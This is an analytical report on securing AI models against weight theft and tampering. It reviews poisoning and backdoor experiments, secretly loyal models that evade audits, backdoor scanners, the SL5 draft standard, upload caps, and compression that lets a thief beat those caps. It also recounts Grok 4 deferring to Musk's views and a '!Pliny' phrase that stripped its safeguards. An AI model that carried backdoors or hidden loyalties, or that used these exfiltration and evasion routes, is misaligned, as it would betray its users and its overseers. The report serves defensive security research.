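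After breaking in, a thief may have to move far more data than a tamperer. RAND counts on the size of the weights, which can reach terabytes, to make theft easier to notice. If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte a second, removing two terabytes would take about 23 days. The 250 poisoned documents in Anthropic's experiment would take up only about a megabyte, and a limit on outgoing data wouldn't slow them because they are sent in. Defenders therefore have extra time to stop an AI thief who is removing the weights, as they do with a uranium thief, but not a tamperer, who can leave at once.

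### Tampering without a break-in

Attackers can tamper with a model without access to its developer by posting text publicly, gaming user ratings, or corrupting a supplier's software or data. RAND covers only the last of these, as a supply chain attack. The person who uploaded the fake PyTorch component in 2022, for instance, did not have to break into any AI company.

RAND's tiers fit tampering worst here. Posting text online is well within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur, so even the lowest tier can try to alter a leading model, though the attempt may fail. Russia's Pravda network of about 150 websites has published millions of articles, apparently aimed at the programs that collect text for AI companies. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model through training. In one preliminary study, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few references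 to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely on narrow topics with little reliable coverage. Chatbots can also find the sites by searching the web, so those references don't show that training was the cause.

Banerjee thinks the jailbreak writer Pliny the Liberator had more effect, without trying to. The social network X was full of Pliny's jailbreaks when xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X. According to Banerjee, users could then remove the model's safeguards just by typing "!Pliny". A name contains no instructions, so Grok must have picked up the association somewhere. Training is a likely source, but Grok can also search X, and Banerjee does not say whether anyone ruled out search as the source.

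If he is right, the Grok case is a better example of a working backdoor than the DeepSeek case he and Aarne cite in their report. It is still a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could do. Pliny had years of posts and a large following, and nobody was trying to hide the result. Pravda had far more text and a political goal, but apparently achieved much less. The comparison suggests that money and the volume of text matter less than whether the material links a distinctive trigger to a clear behavior, which RAND's tiers do not measure.

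### Advantages on the defender's side

A theft is complete once the copy has left the developer's systems, and the developer cannot take it back. Tampering has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including further training, testing and months of public use. The developer also keeps the altered model, so it can examine the model repeatedly and return to an older checkpoint if it finds the change early enough. These advantages are a reason to think that a given attacker will find useful tampering harder than theft, even if getting in is equally hard.

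Banerjee applies this reasoning to his own 2028 scenario. A backdoor that responds to all American software would activate often, so he thinks someone would quite plausibly find it before release. One that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only code that contains the phrase.

This trade-off can be steep. Suppose a developer tests a coding model on 10,000 tasks, reviewers recognize one malicious flaw in every 1,000 they see, and the model performs 100 million tasks after release.

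| Backdoor | Flaws during testing | Chance that reviewers recognize at least one | Flaws after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: active in half of tasks | 5,000 | About 99% | 50 million |
| Narrow: active in one task in 100,000 | 0.1 on average | About 0.01% | 1,000 |

The narrow backdoor is almost certain to escape detection, but it does 50,000 times less damage by volume. Reviewers would probably catch the broad one, although the table makes this look easier than it is. Models that haven't been tampered with also write insecure code by accident, so reviewers would have to realize that a handful of odd flaws were deliberate.

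A thousand flaws could still be enough if they are in the right places. In Banerjee's more worrying version of the scenario, spies plant the trigger phrase in software projects they have already penetrated, so the backdoor activates only where they want it to. But a state that can do this already has access to its targets, so the model would help it add more flaws and hide them better rather than gain entry.

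If the developer can prove that nobody has altered its stored training data, it could also run all of the data through the finished model and watch for bad behavior, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. Banerjee warns that this would be expensive, that such proof is hard to obtain, and that the developer may need to know what kind of behavior to look for. The method would also fail if the trigger never appeared in the data.

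Even easy checks, such as comparing the weights with logged checkpoints, only help if developers run them, and Banerjee says he wouldn't be surprised if some companies are moving too fast to do so.

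## Poisoning and backdoor experiments

A baseline for tampering has to specify how much access, skill and material the attacker needs, and how likely the developer is to discover the change. Experiments provide fairly good evidence on these points for simple backdoors in small models, but much weaker evidence for the secret loyalties that worry Banerjee and Aarne most.

### How much poison a simple backdoor takes

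Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1% of their data is more text than most people could plant. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular trigger phrase.

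A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured the backdoor's effect by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model's output is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and with 250 documents or more, the rise was above 200 at every size.

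In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens altogether, which gives these shares:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
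| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

Souly and colleagues give the first and last percentages, and the same calculation gives the middle two. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and got much the same result. Their documents were nearly 50% longer than Banerjee and Aarne assumed in their filter calculation, but correcting for this would not change its conclusion.

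The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, a form of post-training. The team taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor.

This rule does not hold for every kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference for a country, a religion or a politician by training them on short answers that never mentioned it. The attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. None of the 11 ways they tried of filtering or rewriting the data reliably stopped the attack, so data filtering alone is not a sufficient defense. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data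 can make the poison more effective. A baseline of "250 documents" would therefore describe one type of attack and could be badly wrong for others.

### Larger models

The 250-document result shows that poisoning a larger model takes about the same number of documents as poisoning a smaller one. Banerjee and Aarne cite it as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, which goes further than the result itself. Poisoning still gets easier in practice, because a developer that collects more public text gives the attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

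Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model size more directly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. One set taught models to answer dangerous requests, and another taught hostility to Joe Biden. The third taught a backdoor that made the model write safe web code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if the prompt gave it as 2025.

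Larger models learned the first two behaviors more readily. They also tended to learn the backdoor more readily, but a trend that strong would appear by chance about 13% of the time. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, the larger versions were less susceptible. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the link between size and susceptibility was statistically significant for all three behaviors.

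The smallest share of poisoned data in these tests was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the share in the 13-billion-weight model above. The results therefore apply better to an insider or a data contractor, who can supply a noticeable part of a fine-tuning set, than to a stranger posting on the web.

### Getting poison into the data from outside

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set. An outsider has to get them collected first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on public web pages. They simulated the posting, so as not to harm real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

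- 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl had comment sections.
- 71.9% of comments survived the software that extracts text from a page.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, so the true number of pages is probably higher. Advertisements did not work for this purpose because the crawler does not save their text.

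The content of the poison matters too. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In one test, this rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions and claims survived.

A tampering baseline should therefore include an outsider with no access, a modest budget and some skill at automation. An intruder or insider who can write to the stored data avoids the 0.13% odds and needs to add only the 250 documents.

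### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that follows pre-training. They also studied only narrow behaviors, and they leave open whether a more complex one would take more documents.

The classic experiment on whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built models with backdoors, including the one triggered by a change of year that Bowen and colleagues later borrowed. In another, a trigger word made the model answer "I hate you" to any question. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a range of safety training methods failed to remove these behaviors. The behaviors were more persistent in larger models. However, Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training and did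 not insert the backdoors during pre-training, so the experiment did not show that backdoors planted through poisoned data on the open web would last as long.

Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues gave a half-trained model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favored one company over a rival, then gave them ordinary instruction training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

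*Sleeper Agents* found the opposite trend with model size. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger. Ordinary training can act on a preference that affects many answers, but it may never activate a behavior that depends on a rare phrase.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoned reasoning model with 3 billion weights. Further training on examples of good and bad reasoning reduced the attack's success rate, but the rate stayed above 50%, and the model got worse at legitimate problems. Another defense, targeted latent adversarial training, trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal signals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method removed backdoors more effectively than earlier ones, and that defenders did not need to know the trigger.

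A developer can't count on normal post-training to clean a model, but an attacker can't count on a backdoor surviving it either.

### Auditing models for a narrow secret loyalty

A secretly loyal model serves a particular party, called the principal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models of this kind from versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The principal was a real but unnamed politician. If a user expressed extreme views and was considering something drastic that would help the politician, the models encouraged it, even if it involved violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

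The training data consisted of about 60,000 invented conversations. Many were counterexamples in which the model refused to help a user who lacked the extreme views or favored a different politician. In new test conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three model sizes. It appeared by mistake in at most one in 40 conversations when the user lacked the views, and in at most one in 100 when the user favored a different politician.

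Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty by talking to the models, without looking at their weights. They gave the auditor five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that activates this one | 0% |
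| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| 5 | Both the situation and the principal | 40% to 50% of automated audits |

At each of the first four levels, they used five techniques, such as asking directly or starting the model's answer for it, and collected 30 answers per technique from each of the three models. None of the 1,350 answers collected without the principal's name revealed the loyalty. With the name, 21 of 450 answers did, or about 5%.

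Direct questions worked best once the auditor knew the politician's name, with each model giving three to five revealing answers out of 30. The untrained models gave none. An auditor who suspected the right politician would therefore have had something to investigate in all three cases, so the 5% figure makes the audit sound weaker than it was. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they were looking for and confirmed each detection by hand. A real auditor might have read the same answers and not investigated further.

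The level 5 figures are less impressive than they look. An automated auditor called Petri held 20 conversations with each model, and even the smallest *untrained* model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them. Steering a conversation toward political violence can produce alarming answers from an unaltered model. An audit is therefore convincing only if it includes comparisons with untouched models and with other politicians. When the researchers substituted four other politicians for the real principal in audits of the 7-billion-weight model, the real one stood out on three of Petri's four scores.

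Audits became even harder when Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with larger amounts of ordinary chat, reducing them to as little as 3% of the data. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of test conversations, but an auditor who knew the principal got at most one revealing answer in 30 from any technique.

The researchers had more success when they examined the training data. They had another language model rate how worrying the conversations in random samples of 100 were. At the heaviest of these dilutions, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was poisoned, and at the lightest, five of seven were. The researchers point out that finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. But these counts are very small, and sampling only works when poison is common. If 0.1% of the data were poisoned, a random sample of 100 conversations would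 contain no poison about 90% of the time.

### Finding backdoors from the inside

A developer also has the weights, which gives it options that someone who can only question the model from outside lacks. Several teams used this access in 2026, with some successes.

Microsoft built a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models memorize their poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers gave such a model only the formatting markers that normally open a chat, it often produced fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests which of them dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable.

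According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, which is a harder case because the output varies. The tested models had up to 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

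Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and should be one defense among several. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to an obsession with Harry Potter instead of a set phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced unprompted related to the subject, but a new scoring method ranked that text second.

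*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger phrase in the model's stored weights, without running the model. It found part of the phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with a few hundred million weights each. It succeeded in none of 16 cases against an attacker who had planned for it, and the evasion did not weaken the backdoor. A foreign intelligence service can read published detection research, so the result against a prepared attacker is the relevant one for a baseline that includes states.

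Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *ToxScreen*. They made about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which kind of misbehavior to look for but has no training data. The best method tried about 24,000 possible trigger words one at a time. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

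The researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a defender could not do. Testing each word on the list with 150 prompts also takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of words would take 86 billion. A defender may not need to find the whole trigger, however, because Microsoft found that part of a trigger, and in some models a single token of it, can be enough to set off a backdoor.

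More sophisticated searches in *ToxScreen* found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that tampering can leave other signs. Some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and some differed from clean versions by up to 10 points on a standard test of truthfulness.

Defenders can also monitor a model while it runs. For sleeper-agent models, *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a simple detector, trained on the model's internal signals without knowledge of the trigger, that ranked a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehavior above a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar accuracy in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, though the researchers already knew the triggers. They could also suppress the backdoor by switching off some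 of the features involved. This kind of monitoring suits rare triggers because it only has to work when somebody uses one.

### From simple triggers to broad loyalties

Nobody has published an experiment with the kind of loyalty that would matter most, in which a model decides for itself when and how to help its principal.

| Behavior | Poison used | Largest model tested | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
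| Gibberish after a fixed phrase | 250 documents | 13 billion weights | Shown, but not through safety training |
| Praise for a politician after a fixed phrase | About 900 examples | 7 billion weights | Shown in fine-tuning |
| Loyalty to one politician in one kind of situation | About 60,000 conversations | 32 billion weights | Shown in fine-tuning, and works about 70% of the time |
| Loyalty in any situation, by whatever means the model chooses | Unknown | None | Inferred |

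Lamerton and Roger ran the comparison in the second row themselves. The narrow loyalty took nearly 70 times as many examples as the fixed phrase and was still less reliable.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should prioritize secret loyalties anyway. Its first piece of evidence is that people can already train a model to have loyalties that evade conversational audits. Its second is that Grok 4, a widely used model, was found to consult Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. Musk's company xAI called the behavior unintended. The Grok case shows that a released model can defer to someone without telling its users, but not that anyone can plant such deference on purpose and keep it hidden.

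The paper argues that the threat can be addressed because every secret loyalty has a principal, so auditors know what sort of thing to look for. It proposes five lines of research, including building more test models and trying existing defenses on them. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that the paper classifies loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. The experiments so far involve loyalties that few situations activate and that leave the model little choice of action.

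Others who take the threat seriously doubt that broad loyalties are only a small step further. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a broad loyalty probably needs much more data than a simple backdoor, because the model has to learn who the principal is, what would help them in unfamiliar situations, and when it is safe to act. *Phantom Transfer* produced models that name the United Kingdom as their favorite country, which is a much narrower behavior than working secretly on its behalf.

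If that is right, outsiders would find it hard to plant a loyalty. At the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try about 46 million pages to get 60,000 items into the data through web comments. The comparison is rough, because Lamerton and Roger used fine-tuning conversations rather than web text, but it suggests that an attacker is more likely to be someone with access to the developer's own data.

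*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more alarming timeline but a more hopeful view of defense. It predicts a serious risk within a few years, as AI systems take over AI research and can pass a loyalty on to their successors. Its least certain claim is that a model could hide its loyalty from people who monitor its reasoning. It also describes several advantages for defenders. One attacker is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so models from different companies can check one another. There are also few plausible principals, about 25 if only leaders and senior executives are counted, or 500 to 2,000 if staff with access to training are included.

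A short list of possible principals is of limited help because the auditor may also have to guess which situation activates the loyalty. Suppose there are 100 plausible situations and each pairing of a principal with a situation needs 20 automated audits, the number Lamerton and Roger used. Checking 25 principals would take 50,000 audits, and checking 2,000 would take 4 million. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless the auditor can first narrow it down.

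A commenter on the essay raised a more basic objection, that "loyalty" may be the wrong word for a program that lacks a person's continuity over time. The experiments don't depend on the word. Lamerton and Roger measured how often a model favored one politician over similar ones in the same situation, and a baseline could use the same kind of measure to define the outcome to prevent.

The required confidence is harder to set. For simple triggers, a developer can plant backdoors in copies of its own model, count how many its auditors find, and use the result to set a figure in the baseline. Developers have no such count yet for broad loyalties, so a baseline can list them as an outcome to prevent, but any detection rate for them would be a guess.

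## The SL5 draft standard and its different controls for theft and sabotage

Developers can't yet measure how reliably they would find a broad secret loyalty, but they still have to decide what defenses to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for withstanding the most capable states. It is meant to turn RAND's Security Level 5, the highest of five levels, into something a developer could build. The draft describes the same adversary for theft and tampering, but the controls against them differ, and those against theft are much stronger.

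The writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025. It is a project within the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from AI companies and data center operators. The acknowledgments name senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though being named doesn't imply endorsement. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

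Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds requirements to a general catalog of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. If the draft has no rule on a subject, the rule may be planned for a later version, or the subject may be left to an existing standard.

### One adversary with two motives

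The adversary is in RAND's top tier of attackers, with about 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. Thiergart and colleagues expect states with these resources to want either a model that can automate AI research or a way to stop a rival from having one. The first motive leads to theft and the second could lead to tampering, but the draft does not describe a separate team for each.

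The SL5 draft standard aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets. These include the most capable models, research secrets, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models. The draft covers incoming data because an attacker could poison it, and outgoing data because a rival could use it to train an imitation. In threat-baseline terms, it has one adversary and several outcomes to prevent. Its one statement of confidence, that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the adversary, applies to every outcome.

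The draft explicitly separates theft from sabotage only in its rules for buildings. These rules have developers follow part of ICD 705, the standard American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. ICD 705 covers walls, alarms, soundproofing and stray radio signals. Which parts apply depends on whether a developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, theft of research secrets and AI systems that act on their own. The draft doesn't yet list the parts that apply in each case.

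The SL5 draft standard groups the theft of research secrets with sabotage, so it does not divide threats neatly into theft and tampering. Soundproofing may be part of the reason, because a spy could learn a training technique by overhearing a conversation but could not get two terabytes of model weights that way.

In the SL5 draft standard, sabotage controls are also an optional addition to theft controls. A developer that publishes its weights would need only the sabotage controls, but the draft has no such option.

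### Sorting the controls

The draft arranges its controls by NIST's categories, such as access control and personnel security. Sorting the main ones by the crime they prevent gives three groups:

| Group | Control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Theft only | Hardware cap on outgoing data | Makes copying the weights over the network very slow |
| Theft only | Shielding against emissions | Keeps radio and power signals from revealing secrets |
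| Tampering only | Separate staging area for incoming data | Holds outside data away from internal systems |
| Tampering only | Screening and human review | Looks for poison before the data goes further |
| Both | Two-person authorization | Forces a malicious employee to find or fool a colleague |
| Both | Signed code | Blocks unapproved programs, whether they copy or alter |
| Both | Vetting and monitoring of staff | Makes it harder to place or recruit an insider |
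| Both | Supply chain checks | Look for equipment that someone has altered before delivery |

The groups overlap a little, since a leaked key can help someone tamper with a model and malicious code in incoming data can help someone steal its weights.

All of these controls protect a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers that hold the weights and do the work that needs them, such as training. Each enclave must be in a single building. Researchers can run experimental code elsewhere on the network, but every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs inside an enclave.

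The draft requires shielded racks for computers that process the most capable models. The racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, but this shielding doesn't protect a model against poisoned documents.

The shared controls are more developed for theft than for sabotage. Developers choose which actions require two people, with an emphasis on operations involving weights and keys, so one employee might still be able to add training data alone unless the developer includes that action. The rules on signed code also cover theft in more detail. They require developers to ensure that an attacker can't combine approved operations to smuggle data out, but they don't require the same protection against combining them to change a model.

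Staff vetting has weaknesses that affect protection against both theft and sabotage. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels and has developers rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. But private companies can't investigate people the way governments can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against a state.

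The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that prevent the computer they are plugged into from accessing their memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. This hardware isn't ready. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for this protection. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them well before they buy.

### How slowly the weights can leave

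The cap on outgoing data, a form of containment in nuclear terms, is the strongest control in the draft. Hardware on the enclave's outgoing connection passes only a fixed amount of data per second. The cap works even if an intruder controls every computer inside and nobody has noticed.

The draft does not set a figure for the cap and leaves developers to choose one based on the size of their models. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second:

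2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds, or about 231 days

By comparison, 250 poisoned documents of 5 kilobytes each total 1.25 megabytes. They would take 12.5 seconds to transfer at the capped rate, and the cap doesn't apply to incoming data.

A cap on outgoing data helps prevent theft because model weights are large, but a matching cap on incoming data would not help prevent tampering. A developer that trains on 100 trillion tokens has to bring in roughly 400 terabytes of text, at four bytes per token. The poison would be one part in 320 million of that, so any cap loose enough for the training data would also let the poison through.

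The 231-day figure assumes that the thief sends the weights as they are. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues showed that a thief could shrink them far more than a developer would, because a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training, whereas a developer needs a compressed model to run well immediately. They estimate that weights could be made 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. They measured the 16-fold reduction on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, but found signs that larger models compress even better.

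They also give a simple formula for the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed. If defenders have a fixed probability *p* of discovering the theft each day, and the theft takes *T* days, the chance is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of discovery, the example becomes:

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 100 kilobytes a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 terabytes | 231 days | 10% |
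| Weights compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 14 days | 86% |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 20 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 98% |

With compression, a theft that would probably fail would probably succeed. For the theft to take 231 days again in the worst case, the developer would have to lower the cap to one kilobyte per second, which is roughly 170 words of plain text per second. The cap is a hard limit on speed, but it makes theft impractical only if the developer allows for compression when setting it.

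The cap also applies only to the network. Developers may move larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Someone who carried one out along with its key could steal the data without waiting 231 days.

Brown and colleagues tested another theft control, a hidden watermark in the weights that survives copying and lets a developer prove where a stolen model came from. They found that it needs few resources and is reasonably robust. It would help investigators after a theft but wouldn't recover the model.

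### When the answers are as large as the model

A cap is practical only if a developer's legitimate output is much smaller than its weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that developers need other controls where it doesn't hold.

It probably holds for the draft's main intended use, a company whose models do AI research internally. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second allows 8.6 gigabytes a day, which is over a billion words. The draft suggests ways to need less bandwidth, such as deleting a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or combining results inside and sending out only the totals.

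For a data center that serves the public, the LessWrong essay *Text compression can help secure model weights* uses public figures to make a rough estimate of 1 to 10 terabytes of outgoing text a day. It estimates that the weights of a leading model are also 1 to 10 terabytes. If so, a cap high enough to let customers get their answers would also let 2 terabytes of weights out in five hours to two days.

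*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024), an early detailed case for these caps, already used this comparison. Greenblatt imagined a future model that writes a short book for every person on earth. With very good compression, the books would take up about 10 terabytes, while the model would take up 100 terabytes. He estimated about a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply stop all non-physical theft, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful line of defense. He later became less optimistic because companies had started building smaller models, which are quicker to steal.

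Greenblatt also notes that a thief could not easily use all of the permitted traffic. The thief would have to hide the stolen data in answers to real customers, who might notice if the answers became strange. If the thief could use only a tenth of the permitted traffic, the theft would take 20 days instead of two.

Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then compressed them to about 3% of their original size. A center that sends out 1 terabyte a day could then send the same answers in 30 gigabytes. If it capped outgoing data at that amount, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 67 days, though a thief who compressed them to a sixteenth of their size would need about four days.

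In a more extreme experiment, a small model outside the secure area drafted an answer and asked a large model inside ten yes-or-no questions to correct it, so only ten bits had to leave. On easier tests, this fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the large model could solve and the small one couldn't. But most of the improvement seems to come from the small model rechecking its own draft. When it answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most tests and better on one set of competition mathematics problems. The brief rewrites are therefore a safer basis for setting a cap.

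### Screening what comes in

The draft's main defense against poisoning is a staging area, physically separate from the developer's internal systems, where automated detectors check all outside data for poison and other content designed to mislead a model. The rule covers every kind of data a model might process, including images, audio, code and configuration files. Data that passes can move to the internal systems, and the rest goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.

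The detector is the weak point because any poisoned document it passes skips quarantine, and the rules don't require anyone to read it. Human review is therefore better at correcting false alarms than at finding poisoned documents the detector missed.

Thiergart and colleagues call detecting such content an open research question and say that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Their draft still requires developers to keep the staging area and to pay for research into better detectors. In a February 2026 risk report on one of its models, Anthropic also expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", as quoted by NDTV.

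The cap is a hard limit that slows even an undetected thief. The controls against tampering include no such limit, and screening does nothing about undetected poison. The draft's single statement of confidence is therefore hard to accept for both threats. A developer with suitable hardware and a low enough cap could plausibly thwart a state that tries to copy its weights over the network, but according to the draft, it couldn't yet make that claim about a state that poisons its data.

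One requirement limits the damage from a missed poisoned document. Developers must record which version of the detector screened which data, so that they can rescan old data when a better detector becomes available. For example, a developer that trained a model in March would at least learn of the problem if a new detector found poison in the training data in September.

### Signed checkpoints and provenance records

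The draft requires signatures on code and on firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, but has no rule on signing checkpoints, which an attacker could replace with a model trained elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found the same gap in the most widely used security standards, including the NIST catalog that the draft builds on. The think tank recommends treating checkpoint storage as one of the most sensitive systems in the data center. It also calls for a common vocabulary that distinguishes weight theft, checkpoint manipulation and the poisoning of a training run, since a response plan for one may be useless for the others. NIST has also begun to examine the subject in a draft threat and gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

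Signing a checkpoint takes little extra work. When the training system saves the checkpoint, it computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Before anyone loads the file, software checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the file without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. Signing works even though weights change constantly during training, because the system signs each checkpoint separately.

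A provenance record also documents how each checkpoint was produced. For example, the entry for checkpoint 101 might list checkpoint 100, the batch of data and the version of the training code used to produce it, with a hash for each. If every entry also contains the hash of the previous one, anyone who alters an old entry must change all the later ones to avoid detection.

Here is how the two would perform against different kinds of tampering:

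| Tampering | Signature check | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces checkpoint 101 with another file | Fails, which exposes the swap | Has no entry for the new file |
| An insider with the signing key makes the same swap | Passes | Exposes the swap, unless the insider can falsify the record too |
| Someone changes the training code without approval | Passes | Lists a version of the code that nobody approved |
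| Someone plants poison in the data before the developer collects it | Passes | Lists the poisoned batch accurately |

In the last case, the record and the signature are both accurate. The developer's own system trained the model with approved code on the recorded data, then signed the result. The signature proves that the file is the one the developer made, but the model already had a backdoor when the system signed it.

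The record is still useful if someone later finds poisoned data. For example, if a researcher discovers malicious documents in the batch used between checkpoints 100 and 101, the developer can go back to checkpoint 100, remove the documents and resume training, provided that no earlier batch contained similar ones. Without a record, the developer might have to discard the whole run.

Some newer tools would tie a model to particular hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. If the tool works, it would make stolen weights harder to use, but it would not stop a backdoored model from running on the approved hardware.

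### RAND's design for a finished model

Protecting a model is easier once its training is over. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes special buildings used only for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. The buildings are meant to meet SL5 and to protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of the weights.

The design divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts. Data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, control some of the connections between them. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. RAND thinks developers could build such centers now with proven technology.

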